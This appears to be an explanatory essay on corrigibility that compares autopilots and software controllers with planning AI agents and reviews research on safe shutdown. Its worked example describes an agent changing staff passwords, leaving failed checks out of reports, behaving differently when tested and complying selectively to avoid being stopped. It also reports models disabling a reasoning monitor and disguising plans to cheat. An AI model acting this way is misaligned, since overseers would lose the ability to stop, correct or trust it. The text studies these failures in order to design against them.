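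The ground-avoidance system's designers ranked avoiding the ground third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. The system therefore waits until the last moment, when almost any conscious pilot would already have pulled up, and the pilot can still override it with a switch on the stick. Pilots almost never intend to hit the ground, so the system rarely opposes what they want.

MCAS didn't meet these conditions. One faulty sensor could make it push the nose down when the pilots had good reason to pull up. A controller that overrules its operators needs better evidence than one that yields to them, because they can't easily correct its mistakes.

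### Who counts as an operator

A controller that yields to 25 pounds of force responds the same way whether a captain or a hijacker applies it, as does a car's steering whether the driver is the owner or a thief. Designers usually rely on the cockpit door or the car key to keep unauthorized people out, and assume that anyone who can reach the controls is entitled to use them.

That assumption becomes much weaker when people can send commands remotely. In December 2015, intruders broke into the networks of three Ukrainian electricity companies and used the companies' own remote-control software to open circuit breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial systems. The breakers obeyed commands from the control room, as they were designed to. Staff restored power by going to substations and operating the equipment by hand,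 which the intruders couldn't do remotely.

Regulation 79 avoids part of this problem in cars. According to its text in the Australian Government's standard, it doesn't generally allow approval of steering systems controlled by signals from outside the vehicle, partly because of concerns about who would then be responsible for the car. This limits the possible operators to the people inside the car, but it also rules out some useful services.

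Software can check identity more strictly than Kubernetes checks its manager names. But stricter checks take time, and an engineer who has lost a password during an outage needs access as urgently as an intruder does.

It often helps to set separate permissions for stopping a controller and for redirecting it. Anyone can press the red button on an escalator, because people can still walk on a stopped escalator and a prank does little harm. Changing the escalator's speed requires a key. This arrangement works wherever the system has a safe state to stop in. Where it doesn't, as with an aircraft in flight, stopping the controller can be as dangerous as misdirecting it, and designers have to restrict both.

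### Operators who are out of practice

Yielding helps only if the person who takes over can do the job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes this less likely. Manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring a machine may no longer be able to run it well. But operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. People are also poor at watching for rare events, so they may be slow to notice a problem. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

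Tests partly support this argument. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots still scanned instruments and handled the aircraft fairly well, even though many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. These are closer to the skills the crews at Nagoya and on the 737 MAX needed most.

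*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent test, conducted in Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. That is a large drop for experienced doctors within a few months. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI, so differences in patients or workload between the two periods could explain some of the drop.

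Both results are reasons to warn operators early, hand over control while the situation is still manageable, and make operators practise without the automation. Neither is a good reason for a controller to refuse to yield, because an operator who is out of practice may still be right that something is wrong.

The problem is harder for carmakers, since they can't send every driver to a simulator each year. The UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. It notes that drivers supervise a system less as it gets better, and requires cars to check that the driver is still involved by monitoring their hands, eyes or both. If the driver ignores the warnings, the car stops. These checks can't detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

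## What changes when the controller can plan

The autopilots at Nagoya worked against a push that the first officer was already making. A planning system can predict that somebody may stop it, compare its prospects with and without that possibility, and act before anyone tries.

### The value of preventing a stop

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to move its customer records to a new database. The agent assigns 100 points to finishing the job and 0 to leaving it unfinished. Staff stop one in five such jobs. The agent could prevent this by changing the password on the account staff would use to stop it, but the time and effort would subtract 5 points from its score.

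If the agent leaves the account alone, it can expect 0.8 × 100 = 80 points. If it changes the password, it can expect 100 − 5 = 95. Changing the password would give the higher expected score as long as the penalty was below 20 points, which is the 20% chance of being stopped multiplied by the 100 points a stop would lose. The agent doesn't need to fear shutdown or dislike the staff to have this incentive. The same calculation applies to any job that the agent has to keep running to finish.

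No autopilot or reconciliation loop makes this calculation. The heater's formula contains only the error and its running total, and Argo CD only compares the live system with Git. A controller can predict without making this calculation. The F-16's ground-avoidance system predicts where the aircraft will go, but it has no way to influence what the pilot decides.

Real attempts can fail, or staff can notice them. Suppose changing the password works 70% of the time. In another 20% of cases staff catch the agent and stop the job for certain, and in the remaining 10% the attempt makes no difference. The agent can then expect 0.7 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 − 5 = 73 points, compared with 80 if it leaves the account alone. If the success rate stays at 70%, changing the password becomes the worse choice once staff catch more than about 11% of attempts. Monitoring can therefore make an agent comply, but the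 agent might recalculate whenever its chances improve.

### Chess robots and final goals

This argument is much older than today's AI agents. In a March 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro used the example of a chess-playing robot, which would try to stop people from switching it off because it can't play chess while it is off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he remarks that a nine-year-old easily understood this, although many very smart people still argued against it.

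In the lecture, Omohundro also considered how designers might restrict such a system, for example by denying it access to its own code. He expected a capable system to treat the restriction as a problem to solve, perhaps by building "proxy agents" to do what it could not do itself.

Changing the robot's goal is no easier. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later post on Omohundro's website, gives the example of someone trying to make the chess robot play checkers as well. The robot would resist because it would end up playing less chess. Turning down a thermostat's dial works better than opening a window because the thermostat doesn't judge the new target by the old one, the way a planning agent might.

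In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. One such aim is survival, since an agent that still exists later can still work on its goal. Another is keeping the goal itself unchanged, which Bostrom considers more fundamental than survival for software. A program that can copy itself may lose little when one copy stops, as long as the others pursue the same goal.

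Bostrom's argument about keeping goals applies only to final goals. Agents routinely change their subgoals when they learn something new, so the agent in the example might readily accept advice to copy the records in smaller batches. The company could see it accept such advice many times and still have little evidence of how it would respond to having its goal of moving the records replaced.

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. An agent might change its final goal to make a promise believable, for instance, or because part of the goal takes up too much storage. Bostrom also dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, for example, but few would say they have a drive to do it.

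### Clark's conditions

Clark's *The Veto Variable* (August 2026) states more exactly when a human override counts as a loss to an agent. The goal must take time to achieve, and the agent must keep running with that goal unchanged until it is done. The definition of success must not require people to exist and live well. The agent must also treat its goal as settled, which for Clark means that it sees no corrective value in an override.

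An override can have corrective value in two ways. It can give the agent information about what its goal should be, which the off-switch game formalizes, or it can stop the agent from completing a mistake. Suppose half of the stops in the database example come when the agent has made an error that would corrupt the records, so finishing the job would be worth −100. Allowing stops still yields 80 points, but preventing them now yields 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 75. This agent can be completely certain of its goal and still prefer to let staff stop it, because it expects them to notice some of its errors.

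Clark's argument shows that a settled agent would be better off, other things equal, if people were less likely to intervene, but it doesn't show what the agent would do about that. The agent could accept the risk, make itself too useful to switch off, influence the people who decide, or try to remove them. Removing people would be a poor choice for an agent that needs them for electricity and repairs. Clark points out that companies and employees face a similar choice with those who oversee them. They almost never attack their overseers, but they often lobby or withhold information.

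Even a benevolent goal gives limited protection. An agent whose goal is human welfare would defeat that goal by getting rid of humanity, but it might still mislead the few people able to stop it. Clark puts their number at about 20,000, counting AI laboratories and regulators, out of 8.1 billion. If the goal is the sum of everyone's welfare, deceiving all 20,000 would reduce that sum by at most about 2.5 millionths, even if the deception destroyed everything good in their lives. The headcount is a rough guess, but a tenfold error would hardly matter. The form of the goal matters much more. Clark accepts that the argument fails if the goal forbids manipulating anyone, or if it counts everyone's loss when nobody can really control the AI any more.

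### Can current models work this out?

Clark tested whether AI models could derive the argument themselves. After fixing the scoring rules, Clark gave the premises, in neutral language, to eight models from eight different developers and asked each what followed.

In a pilot with one answer from each of eight models, none passed. Passing required an explicit remark that the goal's content didn't matter, and no model had any reason to make one. All eight recognised that a possible override lowers the agent's expected success, and five concluded that the agent had a reason to do something about it. The other three objected that the prompt had described the override as outside the agent's control. Clark agreed and rewrote the premise to separate people's *ability* to intervene from their *likelihood* of doing so.

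The main experiment asked each model ten times and collected 79 answers:

| Step in the argument | Answers containing it |
|---|---|
| Possible intervention lowers the agent's expected success | 76 |
| This doesn't depend on what the goal is | 78 |
| The agent has a reason to make intervention less likely or less effective | 60 |

Six of the eight models gave all three steps in most of their answers, the minimum Clark had set in advance for supporting the claim. OpenAI's model did so in exactly half of its answers, often because it hedged the last step. A length limit cut off more than half of the answers from DeepSeek's model.

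The models can evidently follow the reasoning when given the premises. But the prompt included the most doubtful premise, that an override has no corrective value. As Clark says, the result doesn't establish anything about what any deployed system wants. The scoring was also weak, because Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, wrote the question and scored every answer without blinding.

### Doubts about the incentive

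In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent would probably do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. Gallow finds no general bias towards self-preservation. Some desires favour survival and others don't, depending on the choice the agent faces.

Gallow finds a bias towards options that lead to further choices, but this bias can favour reckless options. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which offers the same choice again if the agent survives. More of its possible plans begin with playing, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

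An agent is also biased towards keeping its present desires. Suppose it can either keep its desires and then choose between A and B, or adopt new desires that will make it choose A. The three possible outcomes are keeping its desires and choosing A, keeping them and choosing B, and changing them and choosing A. If each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its desires two times in three. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the broader idea that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They may be right about rationality, but a system built to maximise its score on its present goal would still count a change of goal as a loss.

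Gallow also separates what would be valuable to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people with their aims, but few try to become one, because the attempt takes too much time and will probably fail. In the database example, freedom from interruption is worth 20 points, so an agent that would lose 25 points getting it should not interfere with the staff.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that any intelligent system would protect itself. They are weaker evidence against the claim that agents trained by companies to finish tasks would do so, because those agents' goals aren't random and most of them require the agent to keep running. Clark similarly replies that the goal itself gives the agent a reason to keep running, but concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to make a prediction.

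Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks corrigibility can be a stable attractor, meaning that an agent close to it would tend to move closer. A mostly corrigible agent would want people to find its remaining faults and would help fix them. Clark describes how training could produce such an agent by rewarding it for deferring to people and penalising it for avoiding shutdown. Clark's argument doesn't apply to this agent because it values correction highly.

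The attractor seems plausible for faults that leave the agent willing to accept correction, but less convincing for faults in that willingness itself. For example, an agent that has mistaken an intruder for its operator might accept the intruder's corrections and reject everyone else's. Clark suspects that training tends to produce settled goals instead, but calls this a conjecture and admits that the best current evidence, which shows large differences between models, counts against it.

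Trained models may not have settled goals. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* compares training to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but left them with a jumble of drives, such as pursuing careers and collecting coins. A model trained to complete office work would end up with scattered goals only loosely centred on that work. Training it to behave well would add more goals and leave gaps. For example, ChatGPT for a while refused to explain how to make methamphetamine but would answer if the question alternated between capital and lowercase letters.

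This weakens the picture of an AI with one lifelong aim, but the calculation only requires a goal to stay fixed until the job is done. A model with a jumble of goals could still pursue the database job single-mindedly for an afternoon. With only one job at stake, it would have less to gain from an elaborate plan, but changing a password doesn't require one. Astral Codex Ten itself concludes that messy goals make corrigibility more important. Developers hope to find the gaps and train them away, which won't work if the model hides them.

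### Old failures and new ones

A planning agent can fail in the same ways as a simpler controller, and in others that require it to model its operator:

| Failure | Controller that had it | Form it could take in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correction read as an error | Flux cut five copies of a program back to three | The agent works around a permission that staff have withdrawn |
| Target stored out of reach | Argo CD restored a sync switch from its template | The agent rereads an old task file and drops a newer instruction |
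| Another process continues or restarts the work | Puppet restarted Reddit's autoscaler | Subagents carry on after the main agent stops |
| Influence on the operator's decision | None | The agent leaves a failed check out of its report |
| Different behaviour when observed | None of those described so far | The agent accepts a stop only when it suspects a test |
| Choosing when to comply | None | The agent accepts stops on small jobs and prevents them on valuable ones |

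The failures in the first three rows can happen without any intention to resist. Suppose staff notice a problem and withdraw the database agent's access to one table. The agent gets a "permission denied" message, which a badly configured account would also produce, and it looks for another way in. It treats a correction as a fault to repair, much as the thermostat does. A remedy could borrow from Kubernetes, which records who set each value. The message could include the fact that a person withdrew the access, and developers could give the agent a rule to leave such changes alone.

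An agent's target can be stored in several places that its operators can't reach. Staff might tell the agent in conversation to skip the oldest records, but that correction disappears if the agent restarts and rereads its original instructions. A goal acquired in training is harder to change because it is spread across the model's weights. The staff can't edit those, just as the person pushing Losey and colleagues' robot couldn't edit its software.

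Subagents raise the same problem Reddit had with Puppet. The database agent might divide the records among five helpers, while a scheduler restarts any job that ends early. Stopping the main agent would leave the helpers running, and the scheduler might start a replacement that has no record of the stop. Staff would need to stop the scheduler first, or mark the job as cancelled where the scheduler checks. This works if the scheduler is only restarting jobs as configured, but it may not if the agent set up the helpers because it expected staff to stop it, since it could also have hidden them.

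An agent can influence its operator without touching the off switch. Suppose staff decide whether to stop the job by reading the agent's progress report. If leaving out a failed check loses the agent 1 point but halves the chance of a stop to 0.1, its expected score rises from 80 to 89 points. The switch still works and nothing else can restart the job, but staff are less likely to use the switch because they don't know about the failed check.

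Clark separates this from earned trust, where staff intervene less because the agent has done good work and they have an accurate view of it. The difference is whether the agent changed their decision through its work or through what it let them see. Interventions fall in both cases, so counting them isn't enough to tell the two apart. Staff need a source of information that the agent doesn't control, such as a separate check on the database.

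Engineers normally rely on testing, which is undermined if a controller behaves differently when observed. A thermostat that passes a test in a laboratory will follow the same rule in a bedroom. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced their pollution until the test was over, but Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that did this. An agent that can recognise a test and foresee what follows from failing it might come to behave the same way without anyone intending it. Astral Codex Ten describes developers setting "honeypots", tempting situations that reveal how a model misbehaves. These are useful only while the model can't tell them from real work.

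An agent that chooses when to comply can also build a misleadingly good record. If the chance of a stop is 0.2 and preventing it uses up 5 points, the agent gains from prevention only on jobs worth more than 25 points. It would accept every stop on a hundred jobs worth 10 points each, then change the password on the first job worth 100. The A300's autopilot also yielded only in some situations, but it had few modes and engineers could list them. The agent's threshold depends on its own estimates of the job's value, the chance of a stop and the risk of getting caught, which can change from job to job.

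A thermostat opposes its owner without any information about them, which is good evidence that the older failures can happen without planning or intelligence. Making an agent less capable of scheming therefore won't remove this kind of conflict, and engineers' experience with reconciliation loops and autopilots is directly useful.

A thermostat's behavior is not evidence about whether planning agents will deceive people or evade tests. It would reheat a room the same way whether or not future agents were honest, so watching it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of either risk. For the same reason, the fact that no thermostat has ever lied shouldn't reassure anyone about an agent that could.

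## Designs for AI agents that accept correction

The database agent could expect 95 points if it changed the staff's password and 80 if it didn't. An extra penalty of more than 15 points for changing the password would make leaving it alone the higher-scoring choice, but the agent could then lock the account with failed logins or use some other method that nobody had penalised. Soares and colleagues compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They would rather build an agent that has nothing to gain from resisting. Researchers have tried several ways to do this, most of which resemble something engineers already use.

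### Compensation for being stopped

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI with uncertain motives and a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first sign of defection. The detonator alone is little protection, because the AI can try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether it is destroyed, so that it has no reason to try.

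The simplest design rewards the agent for being stopped. Suppose the database agent gets c points whenever staff stop it. Leaving the password alone is then worth 80 + 0.2c, which beats the 95 points from changing it once c is above 75. If the agent can also guarantee a stop by raising a false alarm, again losing 5 points, that option is worth c − 5 and becomes the best choice once c is above about 106. If the agent lost only 1 point for interfering in either direction, c would have to be between 95 and about 101 for the agent to do neither, and if it lost nothing, c would have to be exactly 100. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that the agent has a reason to prevent the stop if the reward is too small and to cause one if it is too large.

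Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated this problem with an agent running a car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 for each one afterwards. Electric cars earn 1 point at any time. The agent can also give up a tenth of a step's production to lobby for an earlier or later press. One set of runs changed the value of an electric car after the press. The agent lobbied for a delay when the value was 1.5 points and for an earlier press when it was 2.5. At exactly 2 points, it didn't lobby.

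Designers are unlikely to find such an exact figure in advance, so utility indifference has the agent calculate it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give the compensation as

f = E[R_N | no stop] − E[R_S | stop]

R_N is the agent's score for its normal task, R_S is its score for shutting down properly, and E means the expected value. If the agent receives R_S + f when somebody stops it, it gets, on average, the same score as it would have got by carrying on. For the database agent, f is 100 − 0 = 100. Leaving the password alone is now worth 100 points, and changing it is worth 95.

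Bumpless transfer uses a similar calculation, but it matches a heater's output before and after a handover, not an agent's expected score with and without a stop. The heater's controller could never influence whether the operator took over, so engineers only had to prevent a jolt at the handover. The adjustment to the agent's score has to take effect earlier, while the agent is still deciding what to do about the operator.

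The compensating reward also leaves the agent with no reason to keep the stop working. Carey and Everitt explain that an indifferent agent effectively plans as though no stop will ever come. Suppose staff stop the agent through an account that ties up a database connection, and the agent could use that connection to finish slightly sooner and earn 1 extra point. Deleting the account raises the agent's expected score from 100 to 101. The agent deletes it for the extra point, not to avoid a stop, but staff can no longer stop the agent. For the same reason, it might hand work to a faster helper program that ignores stop commands. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work, includes preserving the switch among the aims of this research, and the basic method doesn't meet that aim.

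A variant called causal indifference fixes this. The agent plans for both receiving a stop command and not receiving one, and ignores any effect it might have on which case occurs. If it loses 50 points for failing to shut down on command, deleting the account gains it 1 point if no command comes and loses it 50 if one does, so it keeps the account. But it still has no reason to keep staff informed. If the effort of writing an honest progress report takes 1 point off its score, the agent skips the report, because the benefit would come from influencing the staff's decision, and the agent ignores that influence.

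Holtman builds on Armstrong's compensation and proves that the resulting agent meets all five of Soares and colleagues' formal requirements and has an incentive to protect the main parts of its safety layer. The proof covers environments where nothing is strong enough to break that layer. Carey and Everitt classify Holtman's design as an indifference method and conclude that no algorithm yet meets all of Soares and colleagues' criteria. The disagreement may be partly about which criteria to use, because the informal definition of corrigibility forbids any deception of the programmers, while the five formal requirements cover only the shutdown button.

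### Learning that ignores interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error can come to avoid its operator without planning to. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for bringing in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, and it earns nothing. Its attempts outside therefore average 0.5 points, so it learns to stay indoors, although its owners would rather it brought the boxes in.

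A robot that keeps learning while a person overrides it has a problem similar to integral windup, in which a heating controller keeps adding to its running total of error while a person is in control. Orseau and Armstrong want to exclude those periods from what the robot learns, much as anti-windup excludes them from the controller's total. They call a learner safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions, it eventually acts as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

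Their method treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own choices. When somebody presses the button, the robot follows a separate set of instructions, such as driving itself indoors. Whether this is enough depends on how the robot learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate how much each action is worth in each situation. After an action earns a reward r, they move its estimate towards one of these values:

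- Q-learning: r + γ × the estimated value of the best action available next
- Sarsa: r + γ × the estimated value of the action the robot actually takes next

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot can go to the loading door and then either fetch a box worth 10 points or turn back and earn nothing. The operator makes it turn back half the time. Ignoring γ, Q-learning assigns the trip to the door a value of 10 points, because fetching the box is still the best action available there. Sarsa assigns it 5, the average of the 10 and 0 points the robot earns. If another job is worth 6 points, the robot using Sarsa stops going to the door and does that job instead.

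Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if a robot using it faces a finite number of situations, can get from any of them to any other, and keeps trying every action. Sarsa isn't safely interruptible, but a simple modification makes it so. These results require the interruption to work by changing which actions the robot chooses. If a person instead picks the robot up and carries it indoors, even a robot using Q-learning learns that going outside led to a poor result.

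The proof also allows the robot to ignore the button some of the time at first, which no aviation regulator would accept. Constant interruptions could prevent the robot from exploring enough, so the probability that it obeys starts below 1 and rises towards 1. According to *Corrigibility Transformation*, the guarantee applies only if the robot's description of the world leaves out the robot itself and the shutdown signals.

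A safely interruptible robot learns nothing useful from an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has specified the task correctly. If rain is ruining the robot's motor and its rewards don't account for the damage, the robot will go out in the next storm too, just as a heater returns to its old target after a bumpless transfer.

### A stop as evidence

In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an agent tries to do what a person values but is unsure what that is. It can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If the person stops it, the agent learns something about what they value.

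Suppose the agent thinks its plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. A person who is always right would allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad. A person who errs with probability p sometimes does the reverse, so waiting for their decision is worth 0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10, which simplifies to 6 − 10p.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
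| Act at once | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for a person who is always right | 6 |
| Wait for a person who errs with probability p | 6 − 10p |

Waiting is the best choice until p reaches 0.4, the agent's estimate of the chance that its plan is bad. The two numbers match because the possible gain and loss are equal. In that case, an agent that leans towards acting should wait only if it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it were 95% sure of its plan, it would ignore anyone who erred more than 5% of the time. The agent therefore defers less as it becomes more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified.

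Losey and colleagues' robot arm is the closest engineering example, because it treats a push as information about what the person wants. If its inference is wrong, the person can push the arm again, whereas a confident agent in the off-switch game can decline to switch off.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that this design can fail badly when the agent is wrong about what people might value. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the wider theory behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 points or −50. In one agent out of ten, a programming mistake has reversed a sign, so the agent counts the −50 as +54.

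The faulty agent is still uncertain, but only between 2 and 54, and it prefers either to the safe action. A stop command therefore can't change its mind. The agent is faulty and the risky action is harmful in 5% of games, which costs people an average of 2.5 points per game. That is more than the 2 points they could gain at best. Carey then tries several remedies:

| Stop available to people | Best average result for people |
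|---|---|
| None | Negative |
| The agent decides whether to obey | Negative |
| Hard-coded, and the agent can't avoid it | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but the agent can take a route around it | Negative |
| As above, with a large reward for stopping | 0 |
| As above, with a simple form of compensation, when the detour costs a little | Positive |
| As above, with the same compensation, when the detour pays a little | Negative |

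The large reward fails because it makes even a working agent prefer to shut down. Compensation can be fragile, as in the last two rows, where a trivial change in the penalty for the detour determines whether it works.

Soares and colleagues give a more concrete example of the same weakness. An agent that is supposed to maximise people's inner satisfaction, but is unsure what produces it, would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, yet would still resist being switched off to stop it from drugging people. Carey concludes that a shutdown command should depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that engineers have verified. Reddit's off switch did not meet this standard, since it depended on what Puppet had on record.

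### No preference about how long to run

A fourth approach, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, starts from a theorem that Thorstad explains. Under six assumptions, most of them standard in decision theory, an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown if it prefers what it expects while running to what it expects after a shutdown, and will cause the shutdown if it has the opposite preference. To avoid both results, Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time.

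The database agent might run until noon, when staff stop it, or until evening, when it finishes. Whichever time the job ends, the agent scores 5 points lower if it has changed the password. An agent that compares only runs of equal length therefore leaves the password alone. The longer run would earn more points, but the agent doesn't treat that as a reason to bring it about.

Having no preference between noon and evening, in this sense, differs from being indifferent, because adding a single point to the evening makes an indifferent agent choose it, while an agent with no preference can still have none. This makes the design less fragile than compensation, but it doesn't help if interfering with the stop earns the agent slightly more points however long it runs.

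Flux's ignore rules do something similar when they leave one field to another manager while Flux corrects the rest. An engineer can add such a rule in a line or two, whereas developers have to train an agent to lack a preference and then find out whether they have succeeded. Cullen and colleagues, whose 2026 experiments Thorstad describes, did this in gridworlds, simple computer worlds made of squares. Their agents collected coins and could press a button that changed how long the game lasted. The researchers scored each agent on two measures:

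- Neutrality: how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths. With two lengths, the maximum is 1 bit, for a 50–50 split.
- Usefulness: the share of the available coins it collects, given the length of the game.

The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures. Thorstad objects that an agent can score well on the usefulness measure and still lose a lot. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game or 100 in a long one. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5 coins, yet it gets a perfect score for usefulness because it always collects everything available in the time it has. Thorstad compares its reasoning to that of a tax dodger who decides they will be better off not having paid, whether or not they are jailed, and forgets that paying affects the chance of jail.

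The loss does occur in the coin game, but its size elsewhere depends on who controls how long the agent runs. If staff decide when the database agent stops, it loses little by leaving that decision to them. It would lose more if its job often required it to keep itself running, for instance by renewing its access before that access expired.

*Corrigibility Transformation* raises another problem. Because the agent considers each possible running time separately, it treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain. An agent told to stop at noon might still put effort into plans for the afternoon.

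Thorstad also questions whether the theorem shows that such a design is necessary, because nobody in the theorem's setup asks the agent to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds in the street but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise shut down when asked because it treats the request as a warning or cares about respecting it. That seems reasonable for an agent that understands people well, but Carey's faulty agent also received a clear request and had no reason to act on it.

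### An option to refuse

Rubi Hudson's proposal in *Corrigibility Transformation* begins by giving the agent a free and reliable way to refuse corrections. That sounds like the opposite of what anyone would want, but it makes every costly way of avoiding a correction pointless. The second step changes the score. The agent gets what its action would have been worth if it had refused any correction, plus a small bonus, δ, for accepting:

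new score = original value of the action with refusal + δ (if the agent accepts)

With a bonus of 1 point, the database agent's options look like this:

| Option | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the password alone, refuse to stop | 100 | 100 |
| Change the password, refuse to stop | 95 | 95 |
| Change the password, accept a stop | 95 | 96 |
| Leave the password alone, accept a stop | 80 | 101 |

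The agent receives the new score as soon as it chooses an action and gives no weight to later scores, so it has no future reward to protect and gains nothing by tampering with the scoring afterwards. Hudson proves that until someone sends a correction, the agent can work as effectively as it would have under the original goal.

When another manager has changed a field, a Kubernetes controller can similarly force its own value or accept the new one. The controller follows whatever rule its programmer wrote, but Hudson's agent has to learn to prefer acceptance. If training goes wrong, the agent already has a perfect way to refuse.

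Hudson tested the idea in a gridworld where the agent had to cross two squares to reach a target. One square could shut the agent down through an approved channel and the other through an unapproved one, and each shutdown could be disabled by its own button. The agent was supposed to disable only the unapproved shutdown. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted the approved shutdown 89% of the time in one test and 92% in another. This was close to the maximum, because the square sent its signal only 90% of the time. Agents with ordinary goals accepted it less than 10% of the time.

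Hudson also trained agents that had no option to refuse. In the same two tests, 63% and 80% of them pressed the button that disabled the approved shutdown. Removing the option to refuse had led them to resist in another way, much as Soares and colleagues had warned about penalties.

In a second gridworld, agents picked fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit triggered a correction to their goal. In one version of the test, agents with the transformed goal accepted about 98% of these corrections, compared with 5% for ordinary agents. A large reward for accepting corrections worked almost as well, but those agents often passed up ripe fruit to look for a correction.

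The third experiment gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Hudson told the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if they planned to cheat. Models that knew how to disable the monitor did so 73% of the time, but adding the transformed goal to the prompt reduced this to 1%. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. The models still tried to cheat 92% of the time, which is consistent with the design because it changes only how an agent responds to correction. This is weaker evidence than the gridworld results because the prompt told the models how to behave, and they may simply have obeyed it.

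Like utility indifference, the design discourages the agent from interfering with the stop only if doing so has some downside for the agent. If deleting the stop account earned the database agent an extra point, the transformed goal would favour deleting it. Hudson acknowledges that an agent might block a shutdown as a side effect of its work. An extended version penalises the agent for creating helpers that aren't corrigible, but it needs a list of the actions that would create them, and nobody has a complete one.

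### Ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks an agent's objectives, much as the designers of the F-16's ground-avoidance system ranked theirs. The agent has five, in this order:

1. Defer to people.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions with large or irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The agent adds up its scores on these objectives, with weights far enough apart that success on a lower-weighted objective can't make up for failure on a higher-weighted one. Suppose the weights are 100, 50, 40, 25 and 1, and the task score ranges from −10 to 10. An agent that disables its switch and acts, instead of waiting for a person, goes from +1 to −1 on deference and loses 200 points. It could gain at most 80 points for honesty, 25 for low impact and 20 for the task, or 125 in total, so waiting always scores higher.

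Nayebi proves that such an agent meets the shutdown requirements in a single round of a version of the off-switch game, and proves a weaker guarantee for longer tasks and for agents that create other agents. Nayebi also shows that no single ordinary reward can guarantee corrigibility in every environment where the agent can overwrite its own rewards and some disasters earn high reward.

The guarantee depends on accurate scores, which developers would have to train the agent to estimate. Nayebi gives an upper limit on the probability of failure when the estimates are slightly wrong. With the weights above, even in the most favourable case, that limit reaches 100% once the combined score is off by little more than one point, on a scale of nearly 400. Wider gaps between the weights would help, but they would also magnify errors in the most important scores. The F-16's engineers had an easier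 job because they could use test flights to measure how often their system got in the pilot's way.

The honesty objective also misses omissions, because it scores only what the agent says. An agent that leaves a failed check out of its report still gets a full score. Nayebi proves that no general method can determine whether an agent that has been tampered with will ever stop being corrigible, although checking a limited number of future steps is feasible.

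### Correction as the only goal

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose an agent whose only goal is to help a particular person, the principal, to understand, direct and correct it. It would do tasks because the principal asked, and it would have no other goal to protect. If asked to maximise a company's profits, for example, it would first check the time frame and which methods were acceptable, and remind the principal that they could change or cancel the request.

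Power steering works in roughly this way, adding force to the driver's input without having a destination of its own. But an agent with this goal would constantly have to work out what would leave its operator in control, which power steering doesn't have to do.

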